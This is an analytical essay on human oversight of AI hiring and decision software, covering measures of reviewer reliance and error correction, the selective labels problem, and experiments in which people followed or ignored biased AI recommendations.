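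In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. In the first block of ten recordings, the AI was right 90% of the time, but the participants' final answers were right only 81% of the time. The share of the AI's right answers that they reversed, f, must have been at least about 9.5%, if they corrected none of its errors, and was about 21% if they corrected all of them.

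The researchers then reduced the AI's accuracy to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Participants now did better than the AI but worse than people had done before seeing its advice. Afterwards, only 12.5% reported without prompting that its reliability had declined. Schlicker and colleagues conclude that oversight could count as successful if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they do no worse than the person alone. The net-gain formula tests the first standard. An employer that has replaced human interviewers should also care about the second, because a reviewer can improve on poor software and still leave the employer worse off than before it bought the software.

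### When the reviewer sees only the advanced candidates

Nora and Tom check every candidate, which is unusual. The ICO describes how a hiring manager may weigh up a successful candidate's score, profile and responses, but reject another candidate in the same application process with one click because of a low automated score. Some reviewers in field studies have also ignored part of the candidate pool.

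Suppose the invented employer's software advances 200 of the 1,000 candidates, and 30 of those 200 should not have advanced. Its other 70 mistakes were rejections of good candidates. If Nora sees only the 200 and judges them as well as before, she fixes about 12 decisions and spoils about 4. The net gain falls from 20 to 8, and all 70 wrong rejections stand.

Applicants do worse than that total suggests. Nora can only turn an advance into a rejection, so her review raises the number of good candidates rejected from 70 to 74. It protects the employer from weak candidates but doesn't move any applicant up.

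Reviewing only the advanced candidates may still be the best use of Nora's time. At three minutes each, reviewing all 1,000 candidates takes her 50 hours and produces a net gain of 20 correct decisions, or one every two and a half hours. Reviewing only the 200 advanced candidates takes 10 hours and produces a net gain of 8, or one every 75 minutes. Reviewing the 800 rejected candidates takes the other 40 hours and produces a net gain of 12, or one every three hours and 20 minutes. The gain per hour is lower for rejections because a smaller share of them are wrong, 8.75% against 15%. An employer that considers only its own staff time will therefore not review the rejections. One compromise is to review those just below the cut-off, where wrong decisions are probably most common.

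All this assumes that Nora can catch 40% of the errors in three minutes per candidate. If she needs ten minutes, the full review takes 167 hours.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

Nora can fail to catch an error because she made the same mistake herself, or because she was right at first and then changed her answer to match the software's. These two causes need different remedies, but d doesn't distinguish between them.

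In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), which builds on the group's earlier paper *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues measure reliance on AI advice with two ratios. Participants make a decision, see the AI's advice, then make a final decision. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept their initial decision, out of those where they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Relative AI reliance is the share in which the person switched to the AI's advice, out of those where they were wrong at first and the AI was right.

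Suppose Nora writes down her own decision on each candidate before she sees the software's. Of the 100 candidates the software gets wrong, she is right about 50 and sticks to her view on 40 of these, so her relative self-reliance is 80%. Of the 900 it gets right, she is wrong about 120 and changes her mind on 100 of these, so her relative AI reliance is 83%. If she never overrides a decision she initially agreed with, she fixes 40 decisions and spoils 20, as before. Her main weakness is that she misses half the software's errors when judging alone, so better information or training might fix many more decisions than urging her to stick to her views, which could fix only ten more.

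Nora's own first decisions are right for 830 candidates and the software's are right for 900, but together they get 920 right. So a reviewer can help even if algorithms predict better than people on average, a finding that forms part of Green's case against relying on human oversight. She needs to be right about some of the cases the software gets wrong, and to know when to insist. If Nora insisted every time she disagreed, she would fix 50 decisions and spoil 120. She also needs to judge independently of the software, since a manager whose criteria overlap with the algorithm's will tend to repeat its mistakes.

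Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. If Nora and the software both wrongly reject someone, the older method counts her as over-relying on the software, although it didn't change her mind. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using the older method and ten using Schemmer and colleagues' method, so "over-reliance" may mean different things in different papers. They also found that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, and recruiters may behave differently.

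In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to defining appropriate reliance as following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. By that definition, Tom relies far too much on the software, because he accepts 94 of its 100 wrong decisions. Yet he would do better if he relied on it completely.

Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as the probability of siding with the AI when the two disagree, and compare a person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They divide the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from siding with the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from siding with it in the wrong cases. Telling people to trust the AI more or less can reduce only reliance loss. They measure both losses in terms of the payoff, so choosing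 the AI when it was about as likely as the person to be right adds little to the loss, even if the AI turns out to be wrong.

### Oversight as signal detection

Signal detection theory makes a similar distinction between ability and readiness to act. Psychologists use it to describe how people pick out a signal, such as a blip on a radar screen, from background noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to reviewers, with the software's errors as the signal. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer can tell errors from correct outputs. Response bias is how much evidence of an error she needs before reporting one.

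*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) gives the standard formulas for sensitivity, d′ = Z(H) − Z(F), and threshold, c = −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)]. H is the share of signals a person reports, F is the false alarm rate, and Z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For a reviewer looking for errors, H is d and F is f. Nora's sensitivity is about 1.8 and her threshold is about 1.1. Tom's sensitivity is zero.

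Suppose Nora's manager wants more evidence of active oversight and tells her to override twice as many decisions. She can lower her threshold, but her sensitivity to errors would stay the same. She would fix about 60 wrong decisions and spoil about 60 right ones, which would erase her gain. No threshold would give her much more than the 20 she gains already. To do better, she would need better evidence or more skill. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists badly designed screens and too little time among the things that stop people from noticing the relevant cues.

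Benk and Miller's experiment shows that recommendations can shift people's decision threshold, the amount of evidence they need before saying yes, without significantly changing their accuracy. In the experiment, 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, some with advice from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations had a lower threshold for saying a theme was present, so they made a different mix of errors. Participants who knew more about the task were better at it, but their thresholds were no different. If recruiters behave the same way, a scoring tool could change how much evidence they need before advancing a candidate, and their total number of mistakes wouldn't reveal the change.

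### How an employer could measure d and f

The cleanest method is to plant errors. The employer adds interview reports to the reviewer's normal workload, some with deliberately wrong scores and others with scores that experts have confirmed, and counts how many of each the reviewer reverses. The planted errors need to resemble real mistakes, because swapped scores for a brilliant and a hopeless candidate are much easier to spot than a score that is wrong because the system misheard an accent. The employer must also ensure that no real applicant loses out because of the test.

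Estimating f this way takes many cases. If Nora catches 20 of 50 planted errors, her true d is probably between 28% and 54%. But at a d of 40%, she stops being useful once f exceeds 4.4%, and her actual f is 2.2%. In 100 correctly scored files, she would spoil about four at the first rate and about two at the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The employer would need many hundreds of correctly scored files to be reasonably sure that she helps.

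Sometimes a malfunction introduces the errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the child-welfare study that Green cites, used a glitch that had shown staff some incorrect risk scores while they decided which reports of neglect or maltreatment to investigate. This let the researchers study real decisions instead of laboratory ones, although many of the scores were only slightly off. When a vendor corrects a fault, employers could do something similar by rescoring old interviews and checking what recruiters did with the faulty scores.

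If the reviewer records her judgement before she sees the software's output, the employer can tell whether the output changed her mind. To find out whether she or the software was right, the employer would still need experts to assess a sample of interview recordings without seeing the score. Recording a judgement first also takes time, and Schoeffer and colleagues note that people may cling to an answer once they have given it. Few recruiters would otherwise judge every interview independently, so the test may measure a more careful process than the one the employer normally uses.

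Comparing separate groups avoids this. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) had some people review legal requirements with an AI assistant and others without one. It counted it as over-reliance when assisted reviewers accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unassisted reviewers got right. Assisted reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its wrong advice.

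An employer can also track the performance of candidates it hires after Nora reverses their rejections. If she had checked all 800 rejected candidates in the example, she would have reversed 44 rejections, 28 of them correctly. Even if the firm hired all 44 and assessed each perfectly, it would learn only that 64% of these overrides were correct. It couldn't calculate d, because it would never learn about the 42 good candidates whom both the software and Nora rejected.

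### What counts as a wrong decision

The invented employer knows which 100 decisions are wrong, but a real employer doesn't, because it never sees how rejected applicants would have done the job. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), a study of algorithms for screening résumés, had the same problem one stage earlier, because its data covered all applicants but included interview results only for those who were interviewed.

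If the invented employer followed all 200 advanced candidates and found that 30 were unsuitable, its software's error rate could still be anywhere from 3% to 83%, depending on how many of the 800 rejected candidates were suitable. The upper figure is implausible, but the data can't exclude it.

Using the results of people who were hired to estimate how rejected applicants would have performed is risky. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) considers a hiring manager who requires more of Black applicants than of white ones. The Black applicants who are hired are then an unusually strong group, so an algorithm trained on their results will overestimate Black applicants in general. The manager may also have noticed things that nobody wrote down. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that in such cases the data can yield a range of possible answers.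 To get a single answer, the researcher has to assume, among other things, that the recorded information accounts for who was selected.

Chen, Li and Mao (2023) offer a partial remedy in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, using the fact that one recruiter might pass a candidate whom another would reject. If applicants are assigned to recruiters more or less at random, the later performance of those whom lenient recruiters pass gives some information about those whom strict recruiters reject. This can't help with applicants whom the same software rejects before any recruiter sees them. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) mentions that a rejected applicant's productivity might become visible at a competing firm, though few competitors would share that information.

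The direct solution is to advance a random sample of rejected candidates. If the invented employer interviewed a random 80 of its 800 rejected candidates and found seven who should have passed, it could estimate that about 70 of the rejections were wrong. The plausible range would still be wide, roughly 35 to 135, but far narrower than before. The employer would have to pay for 80 extra interviews, but no amount of checking the shortlist could reveal the software's wrong rejections.

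Even this uses a later interview as the standard, and interviewers make mistakes too. A decision might be wrong because the software misheard an answer, because experts watching the recording would disagree with the grade, or because the rejected person would have done well in the job. A misheard answer can be checked against the recording without hiring anyone, so a reviewer's d is easiest to measure on this kind of error. But this kind of error may have little to do with who would be good at the job.

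Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that reviewers can't reliably detect unfair decisions until someone has chosen a standard of fairness. An employer might want men and women to pass at equal rates, or might want equally qualified men and women to have equal chances of passing. A reviewer who overrides a score could be right under one standard and wrong under the other.

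## Experiments with biased recommendations

Two research groups have tested people with biased recommendations, much as an employer could test reviewers with planted errors. They showed participants recommendations that favoured applicants of one race, sex or nationality, and recorded whom the participants chose. Participants in the American experiment mostly followed the recommendations and those in the European one almost ignored them, but the bias carried over into the final choices in both experiments.

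### An AI that prefers one race

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online in the US to pretend to screen job applicants. Each participant read a short job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Two of the candidates were White, and two others were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. All were men. Names and memberships indicated their race, for example the name Gary O'Brien or a past role as treasurer of an Asian student union.

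These four candidates were about equally qualified. The researchers had ChatGPT write eight work histories for each job, asked 40 people to rate them, and kept the four with the most similar ratings. The fifth candidate had a résumé written for a different occupation. He was there to disguise the experiment's purpose and to identify participants who weren't paying attention.

Each participant did four rounds, the first without AI. In the other three, which came in random order, the researchers marked each candidate with a green tick or a red cross and presented these marks as an AI's recommendations. In the neutral round, one White and one non-White candidate had a tick. In the severely biased round, both candidates with ticks were of the same race.

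In the moderately biased round, the marks favoured one race about as often as real software does. To find that rate, Wilson and colleagues had three language models match résumés to the job descriptions. The models significantly favoured White names in 92% of tests against Black names, 90% against Asian names and 73% against Hispanic names. For some participants, the marks favoured the non-White candidates equally often instead.

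Participants believed that the researchers wanted to know whether AI tools decide as people do and save time. Everyone earned $8.65, whatever they chose.

The analysis leaves out rounds in which the participant picked the unsuitable candidate or a mistake produced the wrong proportion of recommendations. That left 1,526 rounds from 528 people. Since these participants chose three of the four suitable candidates, every selection was either mostly White or mostly non-White. The table gives the estimated probability that a selection was mostly White, for eight well-paid jobs such as nurse practitioner and eight poorly paid ones such as housekeeper.

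| AI's recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 75.0% | 70.4% |
| Moderate bias towards non-White candidates | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| Severe bias towards non-White candidates | 9.3% | 13.8% |

Without AI, participants chose mostly White candidates for high-status jobs about half the time, and neutral recommendations made no significant difference. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices closely matched the bias in its recommendations. For high-status jobs, participants chose mostly White candidates 75.0% of the time when the AI favoured White candidates about 74% of the time. When the AI was severely biased, it favoured the same race every time, and participants were a little less one-sided.

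### What the 90% means

The 90.4% figure became the headline result. A University of Washington press release stated that under severe bias, choices "followed the AI picks around 90% of the time", and the trade publication HR Dive reported it similarly. Norton (2026), in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, also described the participants as recruiters. They were members of the public, although most reported at least a little experience of hiring or managing people.

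The figure is the probability of choosing mostly White candidates for a high-status job when both ticks went to White candidates. Participants had three places to fill and only two candidates had ticks, so even someone who wanted to follow the AI's recommendations had to pick a candidate with a cross. Someone choosing three of the four suitable candidates at random would include both ticked candidates half the time, so the ticks raised the probability from about 50% to about 90%. Participants accepted about 95% of the men with ticks, while someone ignoring the ticks would have accepted 75% of them.

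The effect is large by any measure, but it applies only to the most extreme bias and to candidates of similar quality. The experiment never tested whether people would follow the AI to a bad candidate, because the AI never gave the unsuitable one a tick. Participants still chose him in 15% of all rounds, and the researchers discarded those rounds. Some of these choices went against a red cross, so discarding them may make people look slightly more obedient than they were.

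### Distrust and the association test

At the end, Wilson and colleagues asked participants about the AI's advice. Only 8% called its quality poor, and 15% said it had not been important to their decisions. The advice still affected many of these people. When a severely biased AI favoured non-White candidates for high-status jobs, those who called the advice poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly White candidates than they were without AI.

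Among people who called the advice unimportant, the effect of severe bias depended on its direction. Bias that fitted common stereotypes, with White candidates recommended for high-status jobs and non-White candidates for low-status ones, changed their choices by 4 points on average. Bias in the opposite direction changed them by 49 points. The researchers favour the explanation that people recognise and resist a familiar prejudice but don't notice an unfamiliar one.

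This idea is plausible, but the evidence comes from very few people. Eight per cent of 528 is about 42 participants, divided between two kinds of job and two directions of bias, so a typical comparison involves about ten of them. Among those who called the advice unimportant, a typical comparison involves about twenty. Wilson and colleagues present this analysis as exploratory. Still, it suggests that an employer shouldn't rely on a recruiter's claim that she ignores the score.

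The experiment also included an implicit association test, which uses the speed at which people sort words and pictures into categories to infer which ideas they connect. Participants sorted faces or surnames by race, along with words such as "competent" and "unskilled". Many employers use similar tests in training on unconscious bias. A random half of the participants took the test before choosing candidates, and the others took it afterwards.

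Participants who took the test first made less stereotypical choices. They were about 13 points more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs, and about 13 points less likely to favour Asian candidates for low-status ones. In its press release, the University of Washington described this as a 13% drop in bias and suggested that including such tests in hiring training might help.

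The statistical evidence is weaker than that suggests. The order of the tasks affected high-status and low-status jobs differently overall (p = .006), but none of the comparisons between particular groups was significant. There was also no sign that the shift depended on what the AI recommended (p = .62). The test may therefore have changed how people thought about race and jobs in general without making them better at resisting a biased AI. Their scores on the test didn't predict their choices.

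### A fair AI and a generic one

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran the European experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and reported it in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). They recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from human resources and half from banking. The human resources professionals chose whom to hire and the bankers chose whom to lend to, but the tasks were otherwise similar.

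The applicants were real people. In the hiring version, 528 members of the public had spent five minutes adding up sets of four small numbers, and got 61 sums right on average. The researchers then trained software to predict who would do well. A "generic" AI used gender and nationality along with other information, and favoured men and Germans. A "fair" AI left out gender and nationality.

Leaving out gender and nationality is a crude way to make software fair, because other characteristics, such as income, can differ between men and women. The researchers first tried a more sophisticated correction, but couldn't get satisfactory results for both gender and nationality at the same time.

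Before choosing anyone, the hiring and lending professionals stated which kinds of applicant they preferred and how much each characteristic mattered to them. Only 17% said gender was irrelevant, and only 10% said nationality was. They then saw a table of these preferences, followed by 12 pairs of applicants, and chose one applicant from each pair. Each profile listed gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score.

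About a third of the professionals worked without AI. The others saw an AI's grades for most of these characteristics and its overall grade for each applicant. The researchers told them which AI they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

An HR professional earned four points for every sum that a chosen applicant had solved, minus a wage of 100 points, and 100 points were worth €4.30. Unlike in the American study, participants could therefore lose money by choosing badly.

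Even when one applicant's overall grade was two levels higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, although the researchers had predicted they would prefer the fair one.

Ignoring the AI's advice was usually a mistake. HR professionals with the generic AI chose applicants who had solved 59.9 sums on average, while the applicants it recommended had solved 64.8. Following every recommendation would have earned these professionals about 84 cents more. Those with the fair AI would have gained about 22 cents. The software was trained on the same pool of applicants it then graded, which probably makes it look better than it is. Still, the professionals had little expertise of their own, since those without AI did no better than random selection.

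### How weak influence reversed a preference

Without AI, the professionals chose women somewhat more often than men with otherwise similar profiles. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and reversed with the generic AI, which also made the professionals less likely to choose Italians.

Advice with so little influence could reverse the original preference because that preference was small and the AI's recommendations consistently went the other way. Suppose that recruiters on their own choose the woman in 52 of 100 pairs, and an AI recommends the man in 90 of them. If the recruiters copy the AI in one pair out of ten and otherwise choose as before, they will choose the woman in only about 48. Their agreement with the AI would still be close to chance.

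The professionals' overrides did nothing to stop the bias because, like Tom's random ones, they weren't aimed at it. To remove a bias towards men, a reviewer has to override the AI more often when it recommends the man, preferably when the woman is the better applicant.

The details of the reversal are less clear. Gaudeul and colleagues present it as a general result in their 2024 conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Their longer report shows it mainly among male professionals, with a weaker effect among women. It also found that the AI's grade for nationality clearly influenced choices, while its separate grade for gender did so only marginally.

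The conference paper concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. This is right if the standard is how much money they could have made. But the AI still pushed their choices in a discriminatory direction after the researchers had controlled for the applicants' characteristics, so a reviewer can undervalue a system's advice and still pick up its bias.

Gaudeul and colleagues also report signs of selective adherence, with people following the generic AI more when it shared their preferences. The stronger effect on men fits this, but other results don't. If people had followed the AI only when it agreed with them, it would have influenced only those who already preferred men, and the gap between them and the other participants would have widened. That gap mostly stayed the same. The report is inconsistent about whether the generic AI had more effect on Germans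 or Italians.

Gaudeul and colleagues looked for one way that fair software might increase discrimination, and didn't find it. The economist T. A. Khan has argued that even an unbiased AI could do this by making a prejudiced employer better informed. For example, an employer might hire a man over a woman unless her work is better by at least two points. If her work would score 7 and his 6, an accurate AI would show that she is better by only one point, and the man would get the job. Without the AI, the employer might misjudge the scores as 8 and 5 and hire her. In the experiment, people's stated preferences influenced their choices about equally with and without AI.

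Official summaries of the study have emphasised different parts of the result. The EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission unit behind it, wrote that overseers had "largely ignored AI advice". The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stressed that overseers were just as likely to follow a biased AI as a fair one, and warned that human oversight might perpetuate discrimination. Someone who read only one of these summaries could easily misjudge how much attention people paid to the AI.

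### What the professionals said afterwards

Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the participants for an hour each, and seven of them later joined group workshops. The interviewees were volunteers, so their views may not be typical, but those views help explain why people do or don't override software.

Many participants saw it as their job to represent their employer. They would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy, and few wanted to challenge the company's instructions. One German banker asked whose perspective they were supposed to take, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Legislators who require human review to protect applicants may therefore be relying on people who believe their job is to represent the employer.

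The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether its recommendations had turned out well. They had received no such feedback during the experiment, so they had no evidence while choosing that following the AI would lead to good results. This helps explain the low rate of agreement.

However, they were confident that they could judge individual cases better than software. Several argued that a person considers how characteristics fit together, while the AI just adds them up. The software could also take combinations into account, but the display meant to help people oversee it reduced its reasoning to a separate plus or minus for each characteristic. This encouraged the misunderstanding and gave people a poor reason to distrust the software.

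People's reports of their own behaviour were of little use. Professionals who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than others to have followed its recommendations. Users of the generic AI and users of the fair AI rated their systems equally fair, although the researchers had told the first group that their AI could lead them to discriminate.

### Why the experiments disagree

Differences in measurement don't fully explain the disagreement. Someone who ignored the AI would have agreed with it about half the time in the European study, and would have chosen both ticked candidates half the time in the American one. A rough model assumes that people copy the AI in some cases and decide independently in the rest. Under that model, participants in the American study copied the AI in about 80% of cases when it was severely biased, while those in the European study copied it in about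 10%, even when it clearly preferred one applicant. This gap needs an explanation, and the experiments differed in almost every respect.

| | Wilson and colleagues | Gaudeul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Members of the public in the US | HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany |
| Material | Five résumés at a time | Two six-line profiles at a time |
| Candidates | Four about equally qualified, one unsuitable | Real differences in performance |
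| Pay | Fixed | Depended on a chosen applicant |
| Warning about bias | None | Explicit |
| Time | Four minutes per round | Between 5 and 30 minutes for the whole hiring experiment |
| Own preferences | Not stated beforehand | Stated beforehand and shown on screen |

The most important difference is probably that the American candidates were equally qualified. A participant who had to drop one of four equally good people had no strong reason to choose any of them, so the AI's ticks and crosses offered a way to decide. The participant lost nothing by following the AI, and an employer wouldn't have either. But it would have seriously harmed the applicants, because a tie-breaker that always favours the same race is discrimination, even if each decision looks sensible on its own.

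Participants could not easily have known that the AI was biased. They saw one severely biased round, in which the AI recommended two candidates of the same race. An unbiased AI picking two of the four equally good candidates at random would do the same a third of the time. To detect the bias, a participant would have needed to see many more recommendations. The experiment therefore shows how easily people pass on a bias they can't see, rather than how readily they tolerate one they have noticed.

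The European professionals knew about the bias because the researchers had told them, but they were no more cautious with the generic AI than with the fair one. Every participant with an AI received an accurate description of it, so there is no uninformed group to show whether the warning had an effect. A 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, cited by Wilson and colleagues, provides some evidence that awareness helps. Its 260 participants chose between German and Turkish candidates and relied less on the AI's recommendations when they noticed that these were biased. Noticing a bias may have more effect than being told about it.

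Money doesn't explain the difference, because the Europeans were the ones who would have gained by following the AI, and they followed it less. But the sums were small, and the Europeans didn't know how accurate the AI was.

There is little evidence that professional experience explains the difference, although it is a more natural explanation, since recruiters might trust their own judgement more than members of the public trust theirs. In the American study, people who reported hiring experience were no less influenced by the AI than others. The European professionals also had to predict how many sums a stranger could do in five minutes, which was outside their expertise because few recruiters ever have to do it.

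The amount of reading probably mattered. Four minutes for five résumés leaves less than a minute for each, and a tick is much quicker to read. A six-line profile takes a few seconds, so the professionals could form their own opinion almost as quickly as they could look up the AI's. *From bias to balance*, a Macquarie University article about disability bias research that included an experiment with 238 HR professionals, reports that people rely more on stereotypes as hiring decisions become more complex. An AI recommendation is another shortcut, and people may use it for the same reason.

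Finally, the professionals had just stated their preferences and seen them summarised in a table. Unlike Wilson and colleagues' participants, they therefore had their own rule to apply before any recommendation appeared.

Neither experiment varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed. A useful experiment would give recruiters candidates of clearly different quality, have a biased AI recommend some of the worse ones, and warn only half of the recruiters. This would show whether people stop following a biased AI when following it means choosing worse candidates, and whether the warning helps.

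### Recruiters on a real platform

A third study, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), is more favourable to human judgement. On a working recruitment platform, it compared lists of candidates made by recruiters searching the CV database themselves, by an AI matching candidates to jobs, and by recruiters and AI together. The recruiters' own lists were fairer by gender than the AI's, and more human deliberation led to fairer results.

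Unlike either experiment, this study looked at real recruiters filling real jobs. But the jobs were not assigned to the three methods at random, so the methods may have been used for different kinds of jobs. A recruiter who produces a fair list when searching a database by hand may also still accept an unfair list that software recommends. In the American experiment, people chose White and non-White candidates about equally often until they saw biased recommendations.

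### From paper profiles to interviews

Both experiments used written profiles, and nobody watched or read an interview. The European profiles included an "interview score", but it came from a short questionnaire about the applicant's motivation and self-confidence. The professionals thought a real interview was one of the most important parts of hiring and that AI was poorly suited to judging it, so they might override an AI's interview score more readily than they overrode these grades.

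The European study also made the reviewer's work unrealistically easy. The generic AI displayed its bias on the screen, with a plus sign next to "Male" and a minus sign next to "Female". Software that scores interviews is unlikely to do this. A bias against an accent, for example, would appear only as low grades for communication. The recruiter would then be in much the same position as Wilson and colleagues' participants, who saw ticks and crosses but not the pattern behind them.

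Their results probably apply best to candidates near the cut-off. An interview system may give dozens of people scores within a few points of one another, and a recruiter with eight places on a shortlist must choose among them. If she takes the highest scores, no one can easily call any of her choices wrong. But a small bias in the scoring will repeatedly decide who gets the last places, and only comparing different groups' results over many vacancies would reveal it.

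A recording could make a reviewer better or worse than these participants. She can use it to check a low grade, but she also sees the candidate's face and hears their accent, and Gaudeul and colleagues warn that people's own biases can easily develop during interviews. The experiments most closely resemble the situation of recruiters who decide from the report alone, as most on micro1's platform do.

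## Experiments on what makes reviewers more independent

The two experiments with biased recommendations differed in too many ways to tell which one made people follow or ignore the AI. Other researchers have changed reviewers' working conditions one at a time. Few of them used hiring tasks, so some of the evidence below comes from simulated court cases and medical diagnoses.

A change in working conditions helps if reviewers reverse more of the software's errors without reversing too many of its correct decisions. On average, people find this hard. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. But 171 of the results also included a measure of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than either people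 alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations.

The same researchers' 2024 meta-analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, found a similar pattern. According to a summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), it covered 106 experiments and found losses from combining people with AI in decision tasks, but gains in creating content. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was better. Results varied widely between experiments, so these averages can't predict how well a particular recruiter will do with a particular interview product.

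### Judging before seeing the score

In most review processes the software gives its assessment first, and the person confirms or changes it. This order risks anchoring, the tendency to start from the first figure one sees and adjust it too little. A reviewer who has to commit to a judgement before seeing the software's assessment should be harder to anchor.

In the first experiment in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements pointing to guilt or to innocence. They rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third. Half the participants gave their own judgement before confirming or changing the AI's assessment, and the other half gave it afterwards.

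On the third case, 66% of those who judged first gave the right answer, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's wrong one. But the advantage mostly disappeared once the first group saw the AI's assessment. In their final answers, 43% of them were right, against 34% of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the AI's wrong answer, but 67 settled on "medium". The AI's mistake had made them unsure without convincing them. A recruiter might similarly move a strong candidate with a low score to the "maybe" pile, which amounts to a rejection if the shortlist is already full.

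The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, three of them with wrong advice. People again judged better before seeing the wrong advice, but the groups performed almost identically at the confirm-or-change step. Of those who had judged first, 31% got all three cases with wrong advice right, compared with 30% of the others.

Judging before seeing the AI's advice may also make reviewers less accurate when the AI is right. In the first experiment, 63% of participants who had already seen the advice correctly judged both cases where it was right, compared with 35% of those who had not seen it yet. The second experiment found no significant difference.

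Earlier experiments had been more encouraging. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Green and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would miss their court date or be arrested again. People were most accurate when they judged first and then saw an algorithm's estimate. In another, by Buçinca and colleagues, people looked for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before seeing advice followed wrong advice less often, but still sometimes followed it.

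There is less evidence on this point from hiring. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) mentions a personnel selection experiment in which people who saw an automated ranking after reading about the applicants were more satisfied with their decisions, and more confident in their own ability, than people who saw it beforehand. This doesn't show that they chose better applicants.

The order of judgement seems to matter most if someone records the first judgement. In the first court experiment, 49 of the 74 people who judged first were right before they saw the AI's mistake, and only 32 were right afterwards. An employer that stored only the final decisions would lose 17 correct answers. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the AI should give the second opinion and that a third party should settle disagreements.

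### How good the reviewer believes the software to be

People may check software less when they think it is very good. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua modeled this idea and then tested it on professional recruiters.

In the model, a candidate is either good or bad, and the software gives a score s between 0 and 1. The number a measures how precise the software is, and p is the share of candidates who are good. After seeing the score, the recruiter should believe that the candidate is good with probability

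P = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1 − p)·(1 − s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter can also investigate at a cost C, which always reveals the truth. This is worth doing only if P lies between C and 1 − C. Suppose half the candidates are good, C is 0.1 and the software gives someone 0.8. If a is 2, P is 80%, so the recruiter investigates and gets the decision right. If better software raises a to 3, P rises to 94%, so the recruiter accepts the recommendation without investigating and is wrong 6% of the time.

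Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters from a freelance platform and paid them their usual hourly rates, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so the right answers were known. Some recruiters worked alone. The others had software that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and their instructions described its accuracy. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback.

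| Software | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Always right | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

The paper's best-known claim is that recruiters did better with the worse software. The 75% and 85% groups differed by only one percentage point in correct decisions, which could easily be chance (p = .52). The difference approaches significance only on a ten-point scale that also counts how confident recruiters were (p = .05 or .06, depending on the analysis). The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75% software spent about ten seconds longer on each application, although they didn't open significantly more of its sections.

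Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the recruiters with the 85% accurate software would have done far better by accepting all its recommendations, because their overrides reduced its accuracy by about 11 points. Those with perfect software still overrode it 15% of the time, and every override was a mistake.

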